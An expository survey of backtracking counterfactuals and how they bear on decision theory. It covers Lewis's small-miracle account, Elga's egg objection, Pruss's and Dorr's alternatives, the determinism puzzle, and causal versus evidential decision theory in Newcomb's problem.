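# Backtracking Counterfactuals and How Agents Reason About Their Choices

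## What backtracking is and where it meets choice

A counterfactual says what would have happened if something had been different, in the form "if A had been so, C would have been so", where A is the antecedent and C the consequent. Philosophers have used counterfactuals to explain causation, ability, knowledge and rational choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) adds that later debate tends to start from these explanations, even the failed ones. A counterfactual backtracks, roughly, when the person evaluating it supposes a different past to explain how the antecedent came about. Usually people keep the past as it was and consider only what would have followed. The difference matters for decision theory because agents compare their options by asking what would happen if they took each one, and part of the answer sometimes concerns the past.

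### The man on the roof

The standard example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson's *A causal theory of counterfactuals* (1977), and Justin Khoo tells it at length in *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited*. You see your friend Smith on the roof of a twenty-storey building, poised to jump, with only concrete below him. You know that he is rational, doesn't want to die and can see there is no net. He steps down and takes the stairs. "Thank goodness," you say. "If Smith had jumped, he would have died."

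Beth, a bystander, disagrees. Smith knew that a jump without a net would kill him, and he wanted to live. So if he had jumped, she reasons, there would already have been a net below him, and he would have lived.

Both speeches sound reasonable, but they can't both be true answers to one question. Smith could have jumped, and it can't be true that he would then have both died and lived. The usual diagnosis, which Dmitri Gallow adopts in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, is that the two claims share an antecedent but differ in content because the speakers hold different things fixed. You hold fixed the bare concrete and ask what a jump would have brought about. Beth holds fixed Smith's wish to live and asks what must have led up to a jump.

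According to Gallow, Jackson himself thought that anyone who argues as Beth does has confused a counterfactual with an indicative conditional, which concerns what is actually the case. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an indicative and plainly true, while "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual and probably false. On Jackson's view, "if he jumped, there was a net" may be reasonable to believe before you look over the edge, but the matching counterfactual is false.

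People who think Beth speaks truly don't have to give her claim the same standing as yours. Khoo points out that however good her argument is, it gives you no reason to think your relief is misplaced. This is some evidence that people interpret the sentence your way by default.

Jonathan Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, complained that philosophers had drawn the wrong conclusion from cases like this one. They thought that reasoning backward in time needs its own standard, and that mixing it with forward reasoning leads to contradictions. He pointed out that the same kind of contradiction can arise without any backward reasoning. If Beth may disregard the missing net, someone else may disregard the height of the building, and then "he would have died" contradicts "he might have walked away". Bennett seems right. The contradiction comes from changing what one holds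 fixed, and direction in time is only one of the things that can prompt a change.

### Three uses of one word

Authors apply "backtracking" to at least three different things, and some apparent disagreements between them are only verbal.

Sometimes "backtracking" refers to a type of sentence. A backward counterfactual is one whose consequent concerns a time no later than its antecedent. Bennett's example is that Adlai Stevenson would have won the 1952 election if he had been President the year after, and Beth's remark that there would already have been a net is another. David Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, the paper that set the terms for most later work, used the label more narrowly. For him, a "back-tracking counterfactual" says that the past would have been different, and it is true by a special standard that applies in some conversations but false by the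 ordinary one. He also noticed that such sentences sound better in English with an extra "have to", as in "there would have to have been a net".

"Backtracking" can also refer to a way of reading a sentence. In "If Smith had jumped, he would have lived", the living comes after the jumping, but the sentence is true only if we first revise the past. On Khoo's account of the backtracking reading, we work out in what circumstances the antecedent would have come true, change history to include them, then play events forward and check the consequent. On the forward-tracking reading, we "punch" the jump into history as it stood and play events forward from there. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) draws the same contrast in causal modelling in terms of background conditions, which must be the same in the actual and imagined worlds for forward-tracking but can differ for backtracking.

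Gallow uses "backtracking" most broadly. In his sense, a counterfactual backtracks if it means that, had things been different at some time, they would also have been different at some earlier time, however slightly and for whatever reason. The term can then describe a whole theory. Lewis is the best-known defender of the forward-tracking reading, but his counterfactuals generally backtrack by Gallow's definition, because he lets the last moments before the antecedent differ so that the change has time to come about. The two descriptions of Lewis are consistent because they use different senses of the term. It is clearer to use "backward counterfactual" for the sentence and "backtracking reading" for the method, and otherwise to state how much of the past a theory changes.

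### Truth at the closest world

The most popular account among philosophers of what makes these sentences true comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed it around 1970 using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. "If A had been so, C would have been so", written A > C, is true when C holds at the closest world where A holds. The closest world is the one most like the actual world by whatever standard of likeness is being used.

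Stalnaker's version uses a selection function f, which takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns a single world f(A, w). The counterfactual A > C is true at w if C is true at f(A, w). Lewis allowed worlds to tie for closest to w. On his version, leaving aside impossible antecedents, A > C is true at w if some world with both A and C is closer to w than every world with A and without C. The two versions differ about a fair coin that nobody tossed. For Stalnaker, either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true, while for Lewis both are false, because the closest heads worlds and the closest tails worlds are equally close.

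The approach explains why adding to a counterfactual's antecedent can change whether the counterfactual is true. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true while "if I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false, because the closest worlds where the second antecedent holds are more distant from ours.

Worlds can be alike in many respects, and context decides which ones count. Quine asked whether Caesar, if he had been in command in Korea, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Either answer can be good, depending on whether the conversation is about Caesar's ruthlessness or his equipment. The roof case works similarly. In your conversation, the closest world where Smith jumps has bare concrete below, and in Beth's, the closest one has a net.

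For the forward-tracking reading, Calum McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* starts from two conditions taken from Lewis. The closest world should match the actual one in every particular fact before the antecedent, and the actual laws of nature should hold in it. These conditions give the right result in Smith's case, because the match in earlier facts leaves him without a net and the laws include gravity. Unfortunately, there may be no world that meets both conditions.

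### The determinism puzzle

Determinism is the thesis that the laws and the state of the world at one time fix its state at every time. Suppose that it is true, and that this morning you chose tea over coffee. Four claims now look plausible. Gallow, whose presentation follows an earlier one by Cian Dorr, sets them out more or less like this:

1. If you had chosen otherwise, nothing would have broken a law of nature.
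2. If you had chosen otherwise, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you had chosen otherwise, something would have been different.
4. If C and D would each have been so had A been so, and C and D together necessitate E, then E would have been so had A been so.

The last is a principle of reasoning, usually called closure. Given determinism, the actual initial conditions and unbroken actual laws together necessitate every truth, including that Everest is the highest mountain and that you chose tea. According to the first two claims, both the laws and the initial conditions would have been the same if you had chosen coffee. By closure, every actual truth would then still have been true. So if you had chosen coffee, you would have chosen tea, and nothing at all would have been different, which contradicts the third claim.

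In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) gives the argument with a blink in place of a choice. He stipulates that every counterfactual in it has the ordinary reading, the one that makes "he would have died" true. Otherwise, a defender might say that "the initial conditions would have been the same" only seems to conflict with the rest because thinking about determinism has put us in Beth's frame of mind. Some sentences do have this effect. "If you had blinked, that would have to have been because of a history differing all the way back" sounds undeniable, perhaps because its wording calls up a backtracking reading. But the puzzle arises within the forward-tracking reading, so separating the two readings does not solve it.

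At least one of the four claims must be given up, and philosophers have rejected each of them. Lewis gives up the claim about laws. On his view, if someone had chosen differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before the choice, when a small miracle, an event that breaks a law of the actual world, would have changed the course of events. Jackson held a similar view. Dorr instead gives up the claim about initial conditions, so that the laws would still have held but the universe would always have been at least slightly different. Bennett had already taken that side. He thought it "just plainly true" that if a certain pebble had rolled when in fact it did not, the whole previous history of the world would have had to be different.

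Few people give up the claim that something would have been different. Giving it up might appeal to incompatibilists, who think that determinism rules out free choice and may be content to accept that nothing depends on what you choose in a deterministic world. Gallow replies that scientists also explain things by describing how some facts depend on others, and we would lose those explanations too. Dorr replies that people given a full description of a deterministic row of dominoes can judge quite well how many would have to fall to ring a bell, and that it is hard to believe all of this skill is an illusion.

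That leaves closure, which Gallow rejects to keep the other three. This is a bolder step than it may look, because Dorr shows that the puzzle needs closure only for possible antecedents and finitely many premises, and standard theories of counterfactuals accept closure in those cases. Closure does have strange counterexamples outside them, for instance when the antecedent is impossible (if I were a poached egg, would I still be a normal human being?) or when there are infinitely many premises. In a letter to Bennett, Lewis sketched but did not endorse a theory that gives up both closure and the rule that one possible antecedent can't yield both C and not-C.

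On Lewis's logic, one can deny the claim about laws, or the claim about initial conditions, without asserting its opposite. "There would have been no miracle" and "there would have been a miracle" may both be false, just as "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" may both be false of a coin that was never tossed. Gallow doubts that this helps, because those who say both can be false usually accept a "might" claim instead, and "if you had chosen coffee, the laws of physics might have failed" is hardly easier to accept than the version with "would".

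### Two ways to weigh an act

One could leave all this to metaphysicians if counterfactuals had no part in theories of rational choice. Allan Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the thought that a person facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. Since people are seldom certain of the answer, the theory weights each outcome by the probability of the relevant counterfactual:

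U(A) = Σ Pr(A > O) · V(O)

Here A is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, Pr(A > O) is the agent's probability that O would result if she did A, and V(O) is how much she values O. The rule is to choose the act with the highest U.

This is the classic formulation of causal decision theory (CDT), which holds that one should choose the act whose expected effects are best. The formula involves causes only through how A > O is read. McNamara follows Lewis in holding that A > O can express what an act would bring about only on the forward-tracking reading.

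In evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on doing it, so Pr(O | A), the probability of O given A, replaces the probability of the counterfactual, Pr(A > O). EDT and CDT usually agree, but they can disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. For example, people who seek out a therapist are more likely to be anxious, but avoiding therapists does not cure anxiety, so CDT leaves that correlation out of the calculation.

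### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb devised the best-known case of disagreement, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box, or both. Yesterday a highly reliable predictor forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

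| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says Nozick meant the case to show a conflict between two principles. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, which favours taking both. But people who take one box nearly always leave with far more money, which favours taking one. Philosophers remain split. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one.

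We can apply the formula for U to this case. Here p is your probability that the million is already there, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose.

- Forward-tracking: U(one box) = $1,000,000 × p, and U(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000.
- Backtracking: U(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and U(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

On the forward-tracking reading, the contents of the box stay the same whatever you suppose yourself to do, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more for every value of p. On the backtracking reading, if you took one box, the predictor would very probably have foreseen it and put the million in the box. The formula and the agent's values are the same on both readings.

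EDT gets the figures in the second line by conditioning, without using a counterfactual. The predictor doesn't have to be especially good for EDT to favor taking one box. Lewis shows in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that taking one box has the higher expected payoff by this calculation when the probability of the million given taking one box exceeds its probability given taking both by more than 0.001. For a predictor equally reliable in both directions, this requires it to be right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

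Lewis favored taking both boxes. He described one-boxers as relying on indicative conditionals ("if I take one box I will be a millionaire") and two-boxers as relying on counterfactuals, but only forward-tracking ones. This leaves out anyone who might agree with CDT that counterfactuals should guide choice but read them as Beth does. Stalnaker had proposed the counterfactual rule in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and his verdict there also assumes that the contents of the box are settled. Stalnaker (1980) wrote that if you have taken both boxes, you should bet that you will not get the million, and that if you had taken one, you should have bet that you would. He saw no reason for regret, since you "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

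Ordinary English usage doesn't settle which of these readings to use. Someone known to insist on eight hours' sleep can say "if I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten" and be understood, so it would be strange to deny that "if I had taken one box, she would have predicted it" has a true reading. *Two-boxing is irrational* discusses the sleeper example but doesn't press the point against Gibbard and Harper, because they can stipulate that the conditional in their formula is forward-tracking. Someone who prefers the other conditional can make their own stipulation, though, so each side needs a reason for letting its conditional guide choice.

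## Lewis: keep the past and allow a small miracle

Lewis took his main example of backtracking from the philosopher P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. It seems that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack, who is usually generous, would help.

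Lewis thought that this argument rightly persuades us, but not for long. If someone then asks whether Jim's pride is doing him any harm, we would say no, because Jack would turn him down anyway. In giving that answer, we are again assuming that the quarrel took place.

Lewis held that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how we resolve the vagueness. Under what he called the standard resolution, the past would have been the same, and the old causes would somehow have failed to have their usual effects. For example, if Jim had asked for help, he would have swallowed his pride. A backtracking argument can lead listeners to abandon the standard resolution, because cooperative listeners look for a reading on which the speaker is right. They gradually return to it once the argument is over. Lewis wanted to know what kind of similarity between worlds could produce the standard resolution.

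### Why Lewis did not just stipulate it

The simplest approach is to build the difference between past and future into the theory. Lewis wrote out an analysis of this kind, close to one of Jackson's, for antecedents about a particular time. On this analysis, we consider every world that

- makes the antecedent true,
- matches the actual world exactly until a short transition period before the antecedent,
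- obeys the actual laws after the antecedent, and
- differs from the actual world in between no more than it must for the antecedent to hold.

The counterfactual is true if the consequent holds in all these worlds. Lewis agreed that this analysis gives the right answers in a wide range of ordinary cases, but he called it an "instructive error". It does not cover "if kangaroos had no tails", which isn't about any particular time. It also rules out exceptions by definition, but Lewis thought that time travel stories could make sense.

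*Backwards counterfactuals* (Rennick and McDonnell, 2025) gives an example of the second problem. Niamh bangs her knee as she enters her time machine in 2020 and steps out in 1970 with a bruise. It seems true that she would have no bruise if she hadn't banged her knee. But if we hold fixed everything before 2020, we also hold the bruise fixed, so we have to call that claim false.

In *Philosophical Papers, Volume II*, Lewis defends the view that a world is nothing more than local qualities arranged in space and time, so the direction of time can only be a pattern in that arrangement. He had already analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he couldn't use causation to explain why counterfactuals run from earlier to later. He also hoped to explain why we think of the future as open and the past as fixed by showing that the future, unlike the past, would vary with what we did now.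 Simply stipulating that difference would not have explained it.

### Nixon's button

The philosopher Kit Fine had meanwhile objected to the idea that a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds at the closest world. His example was President Nixon and the nuclear button. If Nixon had pressed it, we may suppose, a nuclear holocaust would have followed. But a world where he presses it and a small fault stops the signal is much more like ours than a world with a holocaust, so Lewis's theory seems to make the counterfactual false.

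Lewis replied that we should start with counterfactuals we are sure of and work out which standard of similarity would make them true. That standard need not match our intuitive judgments of how similar two worlds are. He supposed that the actual world has deterministic laws, that Nixon never presses the button, and that the button works and nobody could stop the attack once he pressed it. He then compared four kinds of world in which Nixon does press it.

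- In the launch world, history matches actual history until shortly before the press. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, against the actual laws. He presses the button, no further miracles occur, and the missiles fly.
- In the lawful world, nothing ever breaks the actual laws. Because those laws are deterministic, this world differs from the actual one at every time, even in the remote past.
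- In the fizzle world, the extra neurons fire and Nixon presses the button, but a second small miracle makes the signal vanish in the wire. Life goes on much as it actually did, except for a fingerprint on the button, a click on a tape, a slightly warm wire and a shaken president who has drunk more gin.
- In the cover-up world, the second miracle is much bigger. It stops the signal and also removes the fingerprint, the click, the warmth, Nixon's memories and the image of his finger in the light that has left through the window. From then on, this world matches the actual one exactly.

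Fine's counterfactual is true only if the launch world is closest. Lewis got this result by ranking four considerations:

1. It matters most to avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Next, the region of space and time in which the worlds match perfectly should be as large as possible.
3. After that, it is better to avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, even in matters we care about greatly.

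The lawful world ranks below the launch world on the second criterion, because it does not match the actual world perfectly anywhere. The fizzle world requires an extra small miracle and gains only approximate similarity. The cover-up world matches actual history both before and after the incident, but this takes a large miracle, and avoiding large miracles is the first criterion. So the launch world is closest, and the holocaust happens in that world.

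Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, says that Lewis "rigged" these criteria to get the right answer to Fine. Lewis had said openly that this was his method. The ranking is still interesting because none of the criteria refers to earlier or later times. Pruss grants that deriving a difference between past and future from them would be impressive.

### Leaving history and rejoining it

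If the criteria treat past and future alike, the difference has to come from the worlds available for comparison. Lewis claimed that a world can depart from actual history through one small miracle but can rejoin it only through a large one. A change in a few neurons is enough to make Nixon press the button. Erasing the traces of the press would take one sort of miracle for the current in the wire, another for the magnetised grains on the tape, another for Nixon's memory, and so on, as the traces quickly spread. If a small miracle could erase them all, a world that rejoined actual history would rank at least as high on the criteria as the launch world.

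Lewis explained this by how many separate sets of conditions would each guarantee that a given event occurs. Under deterministic laws, there is at least one such set at every earlier and later time. Before the event, there is usually only one, or a few at most, as when two bullets pierce a victim's heart at once. Afterwards, Lewis thought, there are very many, because the event leaves traces everywhere and many different combinations of them are sufficient. A miracle that departs from actual history therefore has to break only the few links from earlier conditions, while one that returns to it has to break the links to all the later ones. He compared this to a wave spreading out from a point, where every small sample of the wave determines what happened at the source.

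Lewis did not think this had to be so. In a world with only one atom, rejoining history would be as easy as leaving it, and he accepted that counterfactuals would have no direction there. He also regretted that he could not connect his asymmetry with the best-known one in physics, the tendency of entropy (roughly, disorder) to increase.

### The run-up to the antecedent

The launch world departs from actual history slightly before Nixon presses the button. Lewis explained why with the example of a match that stays a foot from the striking surface until a certain moment. If someone had struck it at that moment, it would not have travelled a foot in no time. We have to let the moments just before the strike differ too, so that the match can move smoothly to the surface. Lewis hoped there would be no detailed truths about how those moments would have gone, because if earlier events depended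 in a definite way on later ones, that would look like backward causation.

Tomkow and Vihvelin, in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals*, argue that Lewis conflates two claims: that the past would have been exactly the same before the miracle, and that it would have been different, though in no particular way, during the run-up. The run-up can be long. If John F. Kennedy had run for a second term in 1964, he would have had to survive 1963, and this is true in an ordinary conversation about whether he would have won. If dinosaurs ruled the earth today, history would have had to change millions of years ago.

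Lewis's ranking seems to determine how long the run-up should be. A later miracle preserves more of the past, but if it comes too late it has to be large, and avoiding large miracles matters most. If history stayed the same until 1964, Kennedy would have to be resurrected to campaign, while a gust of wind in 1963 might have saved him. Tomkow and Vihvelin, who defend a theory of Bennett's, suspect that Lewis could only say the run-up should be "long enough to remove whatever would have been different if the antecedent had been true", which would explain one counterfactual by another. The ranking avoids this circularity, although it is vague how small a miracle has to be.

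The same trade-off can also give the wrong answer. Pruss imagines that Nixon did press the button, but that the Soviets had secretly fitted the cable with a thousand independent cutters, which all detected the signal and cut it off. Surely, if none of the cutters had gone off, there would have been a holocaust. But it would take a thousand miracles to stop all the cutters and only one, a misfiring neuron, to stop Nixon. Lewis's ranking therefore implies that Nixon would not have pressed the button and there would have been no holocaust. Pruss points out that the problem disappears if we say "if none of the cutters had gone off after Nixon pressed the button", but Lewis meant his theory to cover the shorter sentence too.

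### Elga's egg

Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues against the claim that rejoining actual history takes a large miracle. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg onto a hot pan, and by 8:05 it is cooked. On Lewis's theory, the closest world where she doesn't crack it should be one where a few neurons misfire just before 8:00 and she puts the egg back in the fridge. Elga constructs a rival world where Gretta never cracks the egg, the only miracle is a small one at 8:05, and everything afterwards matches actual history.

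To show how, Elga starts with the actual state of the kitchen at 8:05 and reverses the velocity of every particle. Under Newton's laws, which he assumes for simplicity, the next five minutes would be the previous five played backwards. The egg would uncook, giving its heat back to the pan. Vibrations in the pan and waves in the air would converge on the egg and throw it up into its shell, which would seal around it.

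This is lawful, but it takes extraordinary coordination. Only a tiny fraction of the particle arrangements that look like a cooked egg on a pan would behave this way, and almost all the arrangements close to those would not. If we shift a few molecules in the pan, they hit their neighbours at slightly different angles, the disturbance spreads, the converging waves never form, and the egg sits there and cools.

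Elga then applies this to the actual past by taking the state at 8:05, shifting the same few molecules, and using the laws to work out what must have come before. In the resulting history, the egg never fell onto the pan. It formed there long ago as a puddle of rotten slime, gradually became less rotten, and then warmed up until it looked freshly cooked at 8:05. Gretta remembers cracking it, and her neighbour has a video of her doing so, but the memory and the video also came about through an extremely unlikely coincidence in how particles moved.

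This world contains one small miracle and matches the actual world perfectly from 8:05 onwards. Lewis's criteria give us no reason to think it less close than the world where the egg goes back in the fridge. But Elga's world has a cooked egg in the pan at 8:05, so the criteria no longer support the obvious truth that there would have been no cooked egg if Gretta hadn't cracked one. Lewis had assumed that a world without the event would also lack its traces until a miracle produced them. Elga's world already contains traces of the egg being cracked, even though this never happened there. Elga thinks the same argument works for milk mixing into coffee, glasses shattering and many other everyday processes.

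Pruss accepts Elga's physics but describes a reply that defenders of Lewis could make. "Gretta didn't crack the egg" could be true because she had no hands, because there was no pan or because the egg was never whole. Someone who says it presumably means that the egg was intact and she left it alone. Defenders could therefore require an antecedent that describes a positive event, such as her putting the egg back in the fridge. Shifting a few molecules at random and running the laws backwards is unlikely to produce such an event. But Lewis's theory of causation depends on asking what would have happened if the cause had not occurred, so he could not easily give up negative antecedents.

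Other repairs exclude the slime directly. Douglas Kutach considers only worlds that began with low entropy, as ours did. Pruss objects that fixing something about the beginning builds in the difference between past and future. Rennick and McDonnell, who keep Lewis's framework with two changes, require some period just before the antecedent to match actual history, so that the situation is relevantly similar. This would also exclude Elga's world, but the difference between past and future would then come partly from a rule about what precedes the antecedent, whereas Lewis wanted it to come from the physical facts.

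### Pruss's missing world

Pruss thinks Lewis left out an important candidate, the mirror image of the launch world. In the mirror world, the past is different, Nixon presses the button, and a single small miracle shortly afterwards brings history into perfect and permanent agreement with the actual world. The cover-up world needs two miracles because it matches the actual past as well. If the mirror world's one miracle is small enough, that world should be at least as close to the actual world as the launch world is. It might even be closer, because the universe probably has a longer future than past, so the mirror world would match the actual world for longer. Pruss finds it absurd that everyday counterfactuals should depend on cosmology.

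A small later miracle may not be available in Nixon's case, but Pruss describes a case where one is available and the antecedent is positive. A steel ball has hung one metre above a rubber pad for months. Several torches cut its cable at once, and it falls and rebounds to 90 centimetres. Suppose that, shortly after the actual release, the ball had instead been at 80 centimetres and had not been any higher in the previous two seconds. An earlier miracle would have to change the set-up months before, or somehow cut the cable before the torches were available and then hold the ball in place.

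The pad is much easier to change when the ball has squashed it most. It then stores about 90 percent of the energy the ball started with, and the other 10 percent has gone into heat and vibrations. If the process ran in reverse with 22 percent of the pad's energy missing, the pad would give the ball about 70 percent of the original energy and the heat and vibrations would give back 10 percent, so the ball would rise to 80 centimetres. By Lewis's criteria, then, the ball would have had a quite different past, in which it did not spend the previous moments hanging from its cable.

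Pruss suggests that Lewis's theory usually seems to work anyway because we rarely consider a counterfactual unless we can imagine a fairly ordinary way for its antecedent to have come about. The antecedents we consider therefore tend to be ones that a small earlier miracle could produce, and we never think to look for a later one. If this is right, the asymmetry comes from our belief that causes precede effects, which is part of what Lewis hoped to explain.

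This is a smaller problem for decision theory than for Lewis's larger project. Pruss notes that when someone is deliberating, the agent's own mind is always an obvious place for the miracle. A decision theorist who wants only the forward-tracking reading can also stipulate it, using the analysis that Lewis stated and rejected.

### Mackie on the fixed past

Penelope Mackie objects to Lewis's claim that the past seems fixed because it would have been the same whatever we did now. She denies that we normally keep the past the same when we consider backward counterfactuals. "If there had been ice on the pond this morning, last night would have been colder" sounds true without any special context. She finds Lewis more plausible on counterfactuals about what would have happened later. Even then, speakers may assume only that the past would have been the same in the respects they care about, whereas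 we think of the past as fixed in every detail.

The run-up makes this worse, because nobody thinks that the last century is fixed but the last five seconds are still open. If those seconds would have been different had we acted differently, then saying the past is fixed can't mean that it would be the same whatever we do. Adding that they would have differed in no definite way doesn't help, since nobody means that by "fixed".

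One could say instead that nothing we do now would cause the past to be different. Lewis can't appeal to this, because he explains causation in terms of counterfactuals. Mackie also doubts this is the right explanation, because a completely random future would be causally independent of what we do now, and we would hardly call it fixed. She admits she has no explanation of her own. Her objection seems strong, but Lewis could be wrong about why the past seems fixed and still be right about which worlds are closest.

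### Power over the laws

If determinism is true and you did not raise your hand just now, then on Lewis's theory something would have broken a law of nature if you had. In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), Lewis argued that it follows that you were able to break a law, but only in a weak, harmless sense. You can make a proposition false in the weak sense if you can do something such that, if you did it, the proposition would be false. The strong sense also requires that your act, or something it caused, make the proposition false. You could have made a law false only in the weak sense, because the miracle would have come before you raised your hand, and raising your hand would not have caused it. Throwing a stone faster than light would break a law in the strong sense, and Lewis agreed that nobody can do that.

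Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, identifies the principle that Lewis has to reject: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. As it stands, the principle is surely false. I can get up at dawn, and the sun would rise if I did, but I can't make the sun rise. But an opponent could limit the principle to things that would not have happened otherwise, which include the miracle. Lewis then needs his point about causation to explain why the agent doesn't bring the miracle about. Arif Ahmed has since used bets on the laws to press the question of what such an agent should do.

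Lewis later sketched a different account of ability in an outline found after his death in 2001. *Nihil Obstat*, by Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, discusses this outline. On this account, someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to it, where an obstacle is something that robustly prevents it.

### From small miracles to two boxes

Lewis published his version of CDT in the same year, in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), where he suggested that the competing versions had more in common than they seemed to. His version uses dependency hypotheses. Each of these is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend, and do not depend, on what she does. She works out how good an act would be under each hypothesis K and then averages:

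U(A) = Σ Pr(K) · V(A & K)

Pruss (2010) explains in *Causal decision theory and determinism* that this average is unconditional. The agent gives each hypothesis the same weight whichever act they are evaluating, even if choosing one act would be evidence for some hypotheses over others. EDT would instead weight each hypothesis K by Pr(K | A).

Dependency hypotheses also let Lewis handle chance. If a coin is never tossed, he counts as false both the claim that it would have landed heads if tossed and the claim that it would have landed tails. Gibbard and Harper's formula would therefore give a bet that pays $10 on heads an expected value of zero. But as *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains, Lewis thought there were definite facts about what the chances would have been. If the chance of heads would have been one half, the bet is worth $5.

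Suppose that in Newcomb's problem you actually take both boxes, as the predictor foresaw. In the closest world where you take only the opaque box, history is the same until moments before your choice, when a few neurons fire differently. The predictor made her forecast yesterday, so she still expected you to take both boxes and left the opaque box empty. Her forecast is wrong in that world, however reliable she actually is, and you get nothing.

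Similarly, if you take one box and find the million, you would still have found it if you had taken both. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives Gibbard and Harper's definition of causal independence, which says that a state is independent of your choice between two acts when it would hold under one act if and only if it would hold under the other. The contents of the box meet this condition, so taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more than taking one.

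The argument depends on when the predictor acts. If she scanned your brain and filled the box just before your choice, her forecast could fall within the run-up, where Lewis lets the past differ. He could then no longer assume that the contents would have been the same, and would have to say exactly when the miracle takes place.

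## Keeping the laws and changing the microscopic past

Lewis keeps the past and allows a small miracle, but other philosophers keep the laws. On their view, if you had blinked once more while reading the last sentence, the laws of nature would still have held, so in a deterministic world the past would have been different all the way back to the beginning of the universe. Dorr defends this view and argues that it is less drastic than it sounds, because almost all the differences would have been too small for anyone to notice. He also thinks that Lewis's miracles have more serious drawbacks than their defenders realised.

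### Frank's glass of water

Frank, an imaginary philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a simple, deterministic law, L, which is in fact true. He is debating Nancy, who wrongly believes that L has isolated exceptions. Nobody has given Frank a glass of water. If the distant past would have been exactly the same whatever we did, then L would have been false if we had given him one, and his whole career would have rested on a mistake.

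Dorr finds this absurd, and most readers probably will too. A defender of Lewis could reply that mentioning Frank's career changes the context, so that we hold the laws fixed when we normally wouldn't. But the judgment fits with ordinary reasoning about the past. We might say that if Frank had had some water, this would have been the fifth debate in a row where only the defender of the true view had any. That remark relies on both the earlier debates and the truth of L.

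Dorr tests whether his argument can be turned against his own view. He imagines Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the complete state of the universe during its first million years, together with L, entails that there is no water on her lectern during tonight's debate. On Dorr's view, if there had been a glass of water there, her career would have been a mistake. But this is much easier to accept, since she chose to stake her career on a claim about that lectern. She couldn't have stated the relevant facts in the language of physics, because that would require giving the positions of vast numbers of particles to an absurd number of decimal places. Deterministic laws, if there are any, are probably simple enough for people to state and care about. Dorr's argument depends on this contrast, and if the laws were hugely complex and the beginning of the universe simple, he would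 hold the beginning fixed instead.

Frank's case also causes trouble for regret and choice. Whenever Frank does something foolish, he can tell himself that his career would otherwise have been a mistake, and be glad he did it. Suppose he cares about his career above all else and follows Gibbard and Harper's formula. He always buys ten lottery tickets when he goes out, so he expects to buy them today. He should then think that L would be false if he didn't, which makes buying them his best option. Nancy is worse off, because once Frank persuades her that L is true, she wishes her career had not been a mistake, and it would not have been if she did anything other than what she does. Her best option is therefore always the one she least expects to choose, so she can't settle on anything.

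### How closely the past can match

Ordinary counterfactuals constantly rely on earlier history. "If John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months" requires the last few months to have gone as they did. Dorr argues that an approximate match to that history is enough, since whether John remembered breakfast in those months doesn't depend on the exact position of one air molecule in March.

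Lewis doubted that there were suitable worlds. Small differences tend to grow into big ones, so he found it hard to imagine two deterministic worlds like ours staying almost the same for long. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous. Let Φ(x, p) be the state that the laws produce x seconds after state p, and let d measure how different two states are. For any finite time t and any margin ε, however small, every starting state p′ close enough to the actual starting state p satisfies

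d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε for every x from 0 to t.

So if the past is finite, some lawful worlds stay as close to actual history as we like, for as long as we like.

We also need one of these worlds to make the antecedent true, and the growth of small differences helps. If differences doubled every second, two worlds that differ by one unit now would have differed by less than a billionth of a unit thirty seconds ago. Such growth is why a roulette ball could have landed on any number after an almost identical spin. Dorr expects small differences to grow in neurons too, so there should be a lawful world that matches ours on the large scale until a few seconds before you blink.

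Dorr bases this claim on an unproven conjecture from statistical mechanics, the theory that explains large-scale behaviour by assigning probabilities to arrangements of particles. According to the conjecture, once we know the present large-scale state, learning about earlier large-scale states hardly changes the probabilities of later ones. Physicists use similar assumptions to derive equations that work extremely well. Dorr also needs much less than the full conjecture, since he only needs suitable worlds to exist.

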